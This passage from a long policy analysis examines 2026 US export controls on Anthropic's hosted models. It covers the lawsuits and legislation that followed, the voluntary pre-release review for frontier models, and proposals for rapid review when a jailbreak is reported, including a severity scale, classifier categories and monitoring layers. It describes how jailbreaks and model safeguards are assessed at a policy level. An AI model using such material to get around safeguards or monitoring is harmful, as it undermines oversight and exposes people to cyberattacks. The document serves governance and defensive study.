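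The Harvard essay replies with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that computers run and people can't easily read. A determined engineer can work back from object code to the source code that programmers wrote, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, access to a model should not count as a release just because distillation is possible. The analogy helps only with foreigners inside the United States, since sending object code abroad is still an export. For users abroad, the simpler reply is that Anthropic sends them neither code nor weights. Distillation also takes an enormous number of queries, so it is a better reason to limit heavy use than to require a licence for a single question.

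The government might also invoke the rule that if software needs an export licence, so does a key that lets someone use it. An Anthropic account arguably works like such a key. But the rule seems to concern software that the customer receives along with the key, and applying it to every online login would be hard to reconcile with the cloud opinions.

The regulations exempt published software, and the Harvard essay describes this exemption as a plausible option for Anthropic. But the public could use Fable 5, not copy it. To claim the exemption, Anthropic would itself have had to argue, awkwardly, that public access amounted to publishing the software but released nothing to foreigners.

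If access to a hosted model counts as an export, companies that use one need to check more than who logs in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises them to look for internal tools and autonomous agents that pass requests to a controlled model on behalf of foreign staff.

### Legion's lawsuit

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, challenged the order in court. Legion had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal court in Washington, DC, to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate,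 irreparable, and existential".

According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion says it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. It argues that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main basis for US economic sanctions.

The argument about the limits of export law involves the major-questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. Withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people could well qualify. The government could reply that Congress wrote a broad national-security law because it could not foresee every threat, and judges often defer to the executive in this area. The export statute's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act is a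 more basic obstacle to the claim under that Act. Legion could still argue that the department acted wholly outside its powers, but that is harder to prove.

Legion also argues that the order illegally restricts informational materials. The Berman Amendment, part of the sanctions law, protects trade in these materials, which include books and films. The Harvard essay describes this as a limit that the export regulations lack. But § 4817, which Lutnick cited, does not let the Commerce Secretary control technology described in the section of the sanctions law that includes the Berman Amendment. Legion's argument is therefore directly relevant to one of the order's two grounds. It may still fail, because the exemption in the sanctions rules is for materials that already exist, and a model generates its answer only after the user asks.

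A week after Legion sued, Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", even for deemed exports, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. That left no order for a judge to block, and no ruling on Legion's claims appears to have followed. The government can now argue that the case is moot, meaning the court has nothing left to decide. Courts make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur and end too quickly for a judgment. The order ended quickly, after 18 days, but Legion would also have to show that it could reasonably expect to face another.

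### The Remote Access Security Act

Some of the best evidence against the June order comes from Congress. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would give the Commerce Department power over remote access to controlled items (Chemical Facility Security News, *HR 2683 Passes in House*, 2026). In the debate, the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, who led for the Democrats, said more cautiously that the laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access (Congressional Record, 2026). If Lawler was right, Lutnick used a power in June that the House had voted to create in January but the Senate had not yet approved.

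The debate shows how some lawmakers understood the law. A court could consider their view but would not have to follow it. Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already has. The speakers were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American chips in data centres abroad, although one of them, Michael Baumgartner, mentioned access to tools for offensive cyber operations.

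The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The Commerce Secretary must first determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This definition would fit hosted models far better than the present rules do, and it would cover a foreign student in Boston as well as a developer in Toronto. Baumgartner told the House that the definition was limited to people from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The text that passed has no such limit, so it could support another worldwide order.

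The bill would also add little oversight. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations on remote access, but it would not need their approval, and a letter to a single company might not count as a regulation. The bill does not amend § 4817, so the department would have to base an emergency order on its general powers. The Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists no later step.

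### Why Anthropic negotiated

A company may obey an order without believing it is lawful. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties from the moment the letter arrived, and the department that sent it would also decide on any licence. The order's doubtful legal basis therefore did not slow the government down. Anthropic stayed out of Legion's case and, when asked about it, pointed to a statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership".

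Anthropic did sue the government when the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk in March. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found the designation to be unlawful retaliation. A month later a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge in a parallel case and held that the defence secretary had acted reasonably. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026) reports that a further appeal in the California case was still open in October. The litigation was unresolved after seven months, whereas negotiation over the export controls took 18 days. In June Anthropic could also offer a technical fix, which would not have settled its dispute with the Pentagon.

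The government had its own reasons to settle. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry, and a judge might have ruled that access to a hosted model is not an export. Because the department withdrew the order before a judge could rule on that question, it can still send the same kind of letter to another developer, which would have to decide within hours whether to comply.

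Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable method under existing law. BIS could define the technical features that concern it and put models with those features in a temporary category on its control list. Every developer could then see from the list which models need an export licence, but not whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export.

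## How voluntary is the United States' review of models before release?

Ten days before the June cut-off, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The order does not require developers to accept. But the Commerce Department could send any of them the kind of letter it sent Anthropic, so declining may carry a risk that is not stated in the order.

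### What the order asks of developers

The text in the Federal Register describes a review in four steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other officials.
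2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Confidentiality and intellectual-property protections apply.
4. The developer and the government select those trusted partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

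The order sets no date for general release, so a developer can't use it to work out a launch date. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and nothing in the order limits how long they may have it to themselves. Summaries often mistakenly treat the 30 days as a limit on how long the public waits, including EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, written for universities.

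Industry objected mostly to the length of the review. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. EDUCAUSE reports that they argued a long review would slow releases. This was a fair complaint. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, and a full 90-day review would have had to start in early June, a month before the previous model, GPT-5.6, reached the public.

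The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other possible gaps: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem. It also warns that holding sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

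The order separately directs the Treasury to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning of software, confirm that reported flaws are real and decide which patches should go out first. It attracted less attention than the review, but the review partly depends on it, because a head start helps defenders only if they fix flaws in that time. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

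The order's best-known clause, section 3(c), provides that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This means only that the order is not the source of such a requirement; it does not rule one out. Section 5(a) leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Under section 5(c), nobody can enforce the order against the government in court, so a developer whose review ran to 50 days could not sue over the extra 20.

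CAISI already had a simpler arrangement, in which it tests models before and after release under agreements with individual developers. It signed three agreements in May, and its parent agency had earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, so by the time of the order the Commerce Department had agreements with five of the leading American developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The published descriptions of these agreements don't give CAISI a say in who a developer's first customers are. The executive order added that, and it gave the main decision to an intelligence agency. The Commerce Department is only consulted, and BGR notes that the May draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations.

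### GPT-5.6

The first test of whether review was voluntary came before the framework existed. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had spent about a month previewing GPT-5.6 to the government, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy then asked the company to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), published on 25 June, described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. By then, Anthropic's two models had been under export controls for 13 days.

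OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it gave the model to about 20 partners. Axios reported that the company had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes the arrangement more mildly, referring to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Requiring officials' approval for customers resembles a licence in a way that telling officials who the customers are does not. Fortune (2026) also reported that the government had approved the first customers, so OpenAI's wording probably understates the officials' role. The White House said on 26 June that it continued to collaborate with frontier developers, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

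The model did not seem exceptionally dangerous by OpenAI's own measure. Fortune reported that Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, stayed below the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's voluntary policy on severe risks. In tests against the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. Officials' own tests may have had worse results, but the source who told Axios about the request mentioned only security concerns.

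On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that the public got the model the next day. The restriction had lasted 13 days and, unlike the June order, did not take access away from people already using the model. OpenAI still objected, writing that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses. It treated the limited launch as a stopgap until the framework was ready.

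CNBC reported in July that officials choose who gets early access, while the White House denied that it approves releases. Both could be narrowly accurate if officials select the partners and leave the launch date to the company. In this case, though, OpenAI said the government supported a broad launch unless the extra testing raised concerns, and OpenAI waited for that conditional consent.

### GPT-6 Astra

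OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to the framework at a White House meeting on 4 August, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The administration did not publish the text.

The same week, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and that it would slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means the model, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them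 without a person guiding each step.

The government reviewed Astra under the voluntary scheme, and Altman called the review a "productive process" in an interview with Commerce Secretary Lutnick (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). On 3 September OpenAI released the model to a limited number of customers in Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity work. ChatGPT users and developers were due to get it over the following days (Deutscher, *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). Daybreak participants received $1 billion in credits to help utilities, government agencies and similar organisations improve their security.

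So the more dangerous model had the shorter restricted launch. This may mean that the framework works, because officials could examine Astra during the weeks when OpenAI was building safeguards anyway and didn't need to intervene at the last minute. It may also mean that OpenAI had learned in June what officials wanted and arranged the launch to suit them. Outsiders can hardly tell these explanations apart, because when a company anticipates what officials want, officials don't have to make a request that journalists could report. The delay itself is weak evidence of government pressure, since OpenAI first published the policy behind it in 2023.

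### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps add up to a licensing system, although no single step created one, because the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The think tank sees the June export controls as an implicit threat to every other developer. HSF Kramer, a law firm that advises companies on such rules, similarly writes that the review may be voluntary on its face, but that the possibility of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out.

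In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the threat fairly explicit. Asked in an interview with The Information whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he compared them to past limits on exporting encryption and added that the government had other tools, such as enforcement by the Justice Department. He cited Anthropic as proof that the government would act, saying that the controls came no more than two hours after the company refused to withdraw a model with a known jailbreak. (Anthropic's sources put the letter nearly three hours after the government's deadline.) Michael's comments carry weight because he manages the government's relations with the developers and is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White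 House task force on AI.

Still, the comparison with licensing is imperfect, because selling a product without a required licence is illegal, whereas OpenAI would have broken no law by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Anthropic's case also doesn't show what happens to a company that stays out of the review, since Anthropic had given the government its model before the launch and says it had explicit approval. The government imposed the controls after Anthropic declined to withdraw a model that was already public. The events of June therefore showed other developers that refusing a later demand is dangerous. No large developer has yet declined the review itself, so the consequences of doing so are unknown.

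For the largest American developers, the review is voluntary in law but close to compulsory in practice, because few would want to be the first to refuse. They also lack some protections that licence applicants often have, such as published criteria, written reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. For this reason, the Center for American Progress worries about abuse. In its hypothetical examples, the administration could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leave out its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested. An outsider would have trouble detecting either. The centre accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model.

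### When informal pressure works

There is a good case for starting with a voluntary scheme. The US scheme went from signature to agreement with the main developers in about two months, while the Remote Access Security Act passed the House in January and then stalled in the Senate. Officials can change the threshold for a covered model as capabilities improve, without a formal rulemaking. Developers that cooperate willingly may also provide things that would be hard to specify in a statute, such as versions without safeguards and access to engineers who can explain them. The vice president said in September that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

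Legal scholars have debated for years whether it matters that such cooperation rests on a threat. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *Agency Threats* (2011) that warnings and informal demands suit an industry that is changing quickly, because a regulator that writes a formal rule too early may lock in a mistake. He found them much harder to justify in a settled industry. Frontier AI in 2026 fits Wu's description of a changing industry about as well as any industry could. Jerry Brito replied in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014) that threats let an agency avoid public comment and judicial review. This objection is particularly strong here, because it is doubtful that the Commerce Department could lawfully carry out the threat against a hosted model, and a company that gives in never finds out whether it could.

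Economists have studied the same question in environmental policy. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled a regulator that offers a polluter a voluntary deal under the threat of legislation. In their model, the amount of cleanup the polluter agrees to depends partly on the strength of that threat.

The same reasoning applies to a request to delay a model. Let *C* be what an export control would cost the developer, and *p* the amount by which refusing raises the chance of getting one. It pays to accept any delay that costs less than *p* × *C*. If a developer thought an order would cost it $500 million, and that refusing would raise the chance of one by 20 percentage points, it should accept a delay costing up to $100 million. (These figures are invented.)

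The model's danger affects that calculation only if officials consider it when deciding whether to threaten. A nervous developer will therefore hold back a fairly harmless model, as may have happened with GPT-5.6, which its developer rated below the Critical level. A confident developer may release a dangerous model. Such pressure also works best on companies that earn a lot from foreign users and expect to deal with the government again, which describes OpenAI and Anthropic better than a small start-up.

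The calculation also shows why a threat has to come with an assurance. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a military threat such as "stop or I shoot" works only if the other side believes that stopping will save it. A developer that submits its model, hears no objection and then gets an export control anyway will conclude that cooperation offers little protection. In the formula, *p* shrinks towards zero, because the chance of an order is nearly the same whether or not the developer cooperates. If Anthropic's account of its approval is right, the June order made the government's assurances less credible, even as it made its threats more credible.

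The Constitution sets one limit on what officials can demand in a review. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies in order to punish or suppress speech the government dislikes. That rule would not cover an honest request to fix a cyber safeguard, but it might well cover a demand that a model give friendlier answers about the president in exchange for a quick review. The Center for American Progress considers such demands easy to imagine, though it reports no instance of one.

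If Wu is right, rules should replace threats as officials learn more, but the administration has instead added more voluntary commitments. On 29 September, executives from six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. None of these gives the government a role in approving releases. The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but for now the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

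The Super Intelligence Force took a harsher tone two weeks later, when its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", according to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Michael is to build a system for developers to report breaches, jailbreaks and similar problems early. The force has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October.

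## How can a government act fast without acting wrongly?

When officials hear of a dangerous jailbreak, they have to decide what to do before anyone has fully checked the report. Attackers may use the jailbreak while officials wait for proof, but if officials act at once, they will sometimes take away a useful model for no good reason. No procedure can rule out both mistakes, but a good one makes them less common and corrects them sooner.

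### When is a restriction worth its cost?

A simple formula shows which facts matter. A government should restrict a model while

*p* × *s* × *h* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the reported danger is real, and *s* is the share of the harm the restriction would prevent. *h* is the daily harm if the danger is real, and *c* is the daily loss to legitimate users. The left side is the harm the government can expect to prevent each day.

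Suppose a company reports that a jailbreak lets criminals use a model to break into hospitals and banks. (The numbers here are invented.) Officials think the report has a 10% chance of being right, so *p* is 0.1. They expect a cut-off to prevent half of the harm, so *s* is 0.5. If the danger is real, it will cause $200 million of harm a day. A cut-off will cost legitimate users $5 million a day whether or not the danger is real. The expected benefit of a cut-off is 0.1 × 0.5 × $200 million, or $10 million a day. That is twice the cost, so officials should restrict the model even though the report is probably wrong.

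The next day, testers give the same tasks to other public models, and several do them equally well. Most attackers could switch to one of these, so *s* falls to 0.05. The cut-off now prevents only $1 million of expected harm a day and still costs $5 million, so officials should lift it, even if the jailbreak is as real as it seemed the day before.

The formula also shows how sure officials need to be. At first, a 5% chance that the danger was real would have justified the cut-off, but after the test they would need a 50% chance.

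Much of the argument in June was about *s*. Anthropic's comparison with other models suggested that a restriction would prevent little harm, while officials mostly talked about how dangerous the capability was. Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Firefox's maker, Mozilla, grants in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that an export control can provide "friction and time". He thinks *s* was small but above zero.

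The hardest number to estimate is *h*. Most break-ins do limited damage, but one successful attack on a power grid could cost billions, so an official who wants to keep a restriction can nearly always find a figure that justifies it. In the example, raising *h* to $2 billion would make the cut-off worthwhile again even after the test. Officials can't use the formula to settle a disagreement over *h*, but they can use it to decide what to check first. Running the same prompts on other models takes little time or money, while a firm estimate of *h* may never be possible.

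It is also easy to underestimate how much a cut-off harms users, because some of them are defenders. Krikorian reports that the Firefox team used Mythos Preview to help fix 271 bugs in a single release. As he says, most of the flaws the model finds are not working exploits, but a cut-off still leaves some dangerous ones open for longer, which can cause some of the harm the cut-off is supposed to prevent.

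A government that acts on a 10% chance will be wrong nine times out of ten, if it has judged the odds correctly. In the example, a mistaken cut-off costs users $15 million if it lasts 3 days and $90 million if it lasts 18 days, the length of the June order. Over ten such reports, the nine mistakes would cost $135 million at 3 days each or $810 million at 18 days each. Acting on weak evidence is sometimes right, but a government can afford to do it often only if it tests quickly.

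Restricting as little as possible also helps. Suppose the developer could block only the dangerous behaviour, at a cost to users of $500,000 a day, and this prevented as much harm as withdrawing the model. The block would still be worth keeping after the test, although the withdrawal would not.

Finally, orders should expire, because the estimates behind them go out of date as rivals release new models and defenders repair their systems. Officials have little reason to revisit an order on their own, since they get the blame for an attack that follows its removal, while users bear the losses from a restriction that lasts too long. With an expiry date, officials would have to justify the order again. However, an order could lapse only because the testers were slow. If the danger in the example were certain and *s* were still 0.5, each day without the order would save users $5 million but allow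 $100 million of preventable harm. Officials should therefore be able to renew an order, provided they publish or file a new finding each time.

### A review in 72 hours

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for putting these lessons into law. Rasser works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. He wants Congress to create an independent AI security agency, with CAISI as its technical core, and to give it a new emergency power written for AI models.

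The agency would normally review a frontier model for 30 days before release, with outside validation and written findings. Unlike the review in Executive Order 14409, this one would be mandatory. When someone reported a credible and acute threat, the agency would follow a faster procedure:

1. It spends up to 72 hours checking the report.
2. If the report holds up, it issues a temporary order to reduce the danger.
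3. Independent experts validate the finding.
4. Within 30 days, the agency issues a written determination.

The government would carry the burden of proof throughout. An order would lapse if the government missed a deadline, and developers could challenge orders in court. Rasser also sets out four levels of remedy, so that officials have options between doing nothing and withdrawing a model.

| What the review finds | What the agency can require |
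|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help for people who misuse the model | Conditions on deployment, narrower access and more detailed logs |
| A high-risk capability whose safeguards can fail | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a fix |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and escalation to other agencies |

Based on the public evidence, the Amazon report belonged in the table's top row. Officials who thought the jailbreak gave access to the model's full hacking abilities would have put the report in the third or fourth row. Using the table would have required officials to state what they had found before choosing a remedy, though it would not have ended that disagreement.

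Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough for the agency's review because it would only check one specific claim against results from the pre-release review. He is responding to the objection that nobody can properly review a whole frontier model in that time, when developers spend months testing their own. He also points out that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations.

This is a good answer for a report like Amazon's, which contained specific prompts, code and outputs. Testers could repeat the prompts and try them on other models within three days. The answer is less convincing for judging how much further the same method might go, which Anthropic's tests of the Amazon jailbreak left open. After 72 hours, an honest agency might often have to report that the known outputs were harmless but the method needed more study. That would justify a patch and monitoring while longer tests continued.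 The answer also depends on earlier results, which the agency would lack for a model it had never reviewed.

Rasser's timetable leaves it unclear whether officials could restrict a model during the first three days. He generally puts the temporary order after the 72-hour review, but his fourth remedy begins with an emergency order. In the example, waiting three days would allow $300 million of preventable harm if the danger were real. The agency probably needs the power to impose a very short freeze immediately in response to the most serious reports.

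Thirty days is a long time to wait for the written determination. A mistaken order could last longer than the one in June, and a full 30-day cut-off would cost users $150 million in the example. The agency should have to narrow or lift an order as soon as a test undermines it, even if the determination isn't ready.

For a review to be fast, the report must also reach the right people. In June the warning went from Amazon's chief executive to the Treasury Secretary, and Rasser complains that results should not depend on whose phone number an executive has. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a more orderly route, based partly on banking regulation. Researchers, developers and government testers would send reports in a standard form to a government clearinghouse, which would sort them by severity and pass them to groups of specialists. These groups would have agreed in advance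 on their immediate responses, such as revoking access or isolating a system from the network.

Mehta designed this for models that developers use internally, and suggests extending it to released models later. The advance agreement would be particularly useful for released models. On 12 June, officials and Anthropic spent hours arguing about what the company should do, and a plan both had already accepted could have saved most of that time. Mehta also notes that a jailbreak found in one company's system may work on similar systems elsewhere, so the clearinghouse would have a reason to test other companies' models immediately.

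### Measuring how bad a jailbreak is

Every level of Rasser's table requires judging severity, and in June the two sides had no common way to do so. In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with its Project Glasswing partners, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It runs from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

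The scale gives a jailbreak points on four measures:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The highest score is for output that matches the work of an expert or greatly speeds up an expert's work.
- Breadth is how many kinds of target or attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
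- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full points, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept secret, gets none.

The total number of points determines a provisional level. Reviewers may raise this level, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

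Anthropic illustrates this last rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw just before then would have been extremely valuable to attackers. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner can find the flaw and attackers would gain nothing from the model's help.

Capability gain thus plays much the same role as *s* in the formula. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, blocking one source achieves little. The other measures mostly affect how much harm follows and how soon. But the scale adds its scores, whereas the formula multiplies its terms, so a jailbreak that gives attackers only slight help can still be given points for being easy and well known. Anthropic's stopping rule prevents this only when the gain is exactly zero.

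The outputs in the Amazon report would have scored CJS-0 by Anthropic's own tests. This is some reason for caution about the scale, because Anthropic wrote it just after a dispute in which it had argued that the jailbreak was minor. The scale's baseline is still sensible for deciding whether to restrict one model, but it works badly for a whole industry. If five companies released models with equally dangerous jailbreaks on the same day, each could cite the other four and score its own at zero. A government would need a separate measure of what attackers can do with all of the models together.

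The current version comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. In June its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Forum had proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match parts of Anthropic's draft, and four of the companies behind that draft belong to the Forum, so the new version is probably based on that draft.

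Both resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal as explicitly modelled on it. CVSS has helped security teams compare flaws, but software makers and government analysts have sometimes given the same flaw different scores. People using a shared scale for jailbreaks would probably have similar disagreements.

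### Who should give the score?

Developers can score a jailbreak fastest, because they know the model and can test it without asking anyone, but they have an obvious interest in a low score. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many frontier developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, even when the reports come from FAR.AI. Developers alone decide when to update their safeguards, and they don't guarantee that they will act on a finding at all.

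An industry body would at least make companies use the same rules. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies planned to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body might stop one company from scoring jailbreaks of its own models too generously, but it would be less likely to object if all three preferred a lenient standard.

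*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government set hazard levels for AI, much as the Energy Department already does for nuclear facilities. The Commerce Department's standards institute, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels together and have to publish them within six months. Each level would require particular safeguards, which independent examiners inside the companies would check. Government experts have access to classified evidence that companies lack, but officials who dislike a company could inflate its hazard ratings.

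Independent testers can expose both kinds of bias. In July FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four leading models under identical conditions and measured what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. The test measured only how hard the safeguards were to break, and a weak model with poor safeguards may be less dangerous than a strong model with good ones. Still, officials had no public comparison like this in June, and one would have helped them explain why they had singled out Anthropic.

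The best arrangement is probably for the developer to propose a score within hours and for a government evaluator to confirm or change it within the 72 hours. If they disagree, an independent tester should repeat the work. Anthropic's rule that reviewers can raise a score but not lower it should also require a written reason for every increase. Otherwise an official could rate any minor jailbreak as critical.

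### Staff and controls

CAISI could hardly do this work today. Rasser reports that it has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, and that its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, spends about ten times as much. Even the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, calls CAISI "chronically underfunded". Rasser cites an estimate from another think tank, the Institute for Progress, that a properly equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year. In the example above, one mistaken 18-day cut-off would cost users more than that annual budget.

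A fast review would need people available at short notice as well as money. Lutnick's letter arrived on a Friday evening, so most of a 72-hour review would have fallen on a weekend. An agency with 30 people, many of them busy testing unreleased models, would struggle to keep a team on call. Rasser proposes letting the new agency pay more than normal government salaries, borrow experts from the NSA and the national laboratories, and run its own secure computers for classified tests. Anthropic has promised to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, according to its account of the redeployment.

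The evaluators also need some independence. Krikorian writes that the administration told its AI testing unit to stop publishing while it carried out the June order. If so, the officials best placed to check the government's claim could not tell the public what they found. Rasser would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms to protect them, and would fund the agency through Congress rather than industry fees.

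Developers need the technical means to carry out a narrow order, and in June Anthropic had no way to determine its users' nationality. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that a hosted model's provider typically knows a user's email address, IP address and whatever is on the registration form. None of these establishes nationality, and a user can disguise their location with cheap software.

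An order restricting access to a model should use categories that the provider can already see, because the provider can't find out overnight which of its customers are foreign. It can close any account within seconds, however, so R Street overstates the difficulty when it argues that export controls work only where there is a physical point at which to stop the goods.

Some of those categories concern users. A provider knows which organisations it has vetted, and the exemption of 26 June worked because it named them. Providers could ask more customers to prove who they are, but these checks take time, require sensitive data, and may exclude the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software.

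Other categories concern what the model does. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 already sort requests into four groups. The first is malware and other plainly harmful work, which the classifiers are meant to block. The second is riskier professional work, such as writing exploits, which they also block until Anthropic has better ways to limit it to people it trusts. The third is searches for flaws that other tools can find, which are often allowed, though Anthropic blocks many as a safety margin. The fourth is debugging and patching, which the classifiers are meant to allow.

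A government could use the same groups in an order. For example, it might tell a developer to block all searches for software flaws for a week, except by verified users, while still letting everyone write code or summarise documents. But a jailbreak may disguise one kind of request as another, as in the Amazon report. The developer would then have to block many innocent requests similar to the dangerous one until it had a proper fix. Anthropic says it can adjust the size of its safety margin, which should be much quicker than training a new classifier.

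GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists access control and monitoring as the two safeguards developers apply when they deploy a model. A law could require developers to build both so that they can restrict a group of users or a function at short notice, and to practise doing so before an emergency.

### What aviation regulators do

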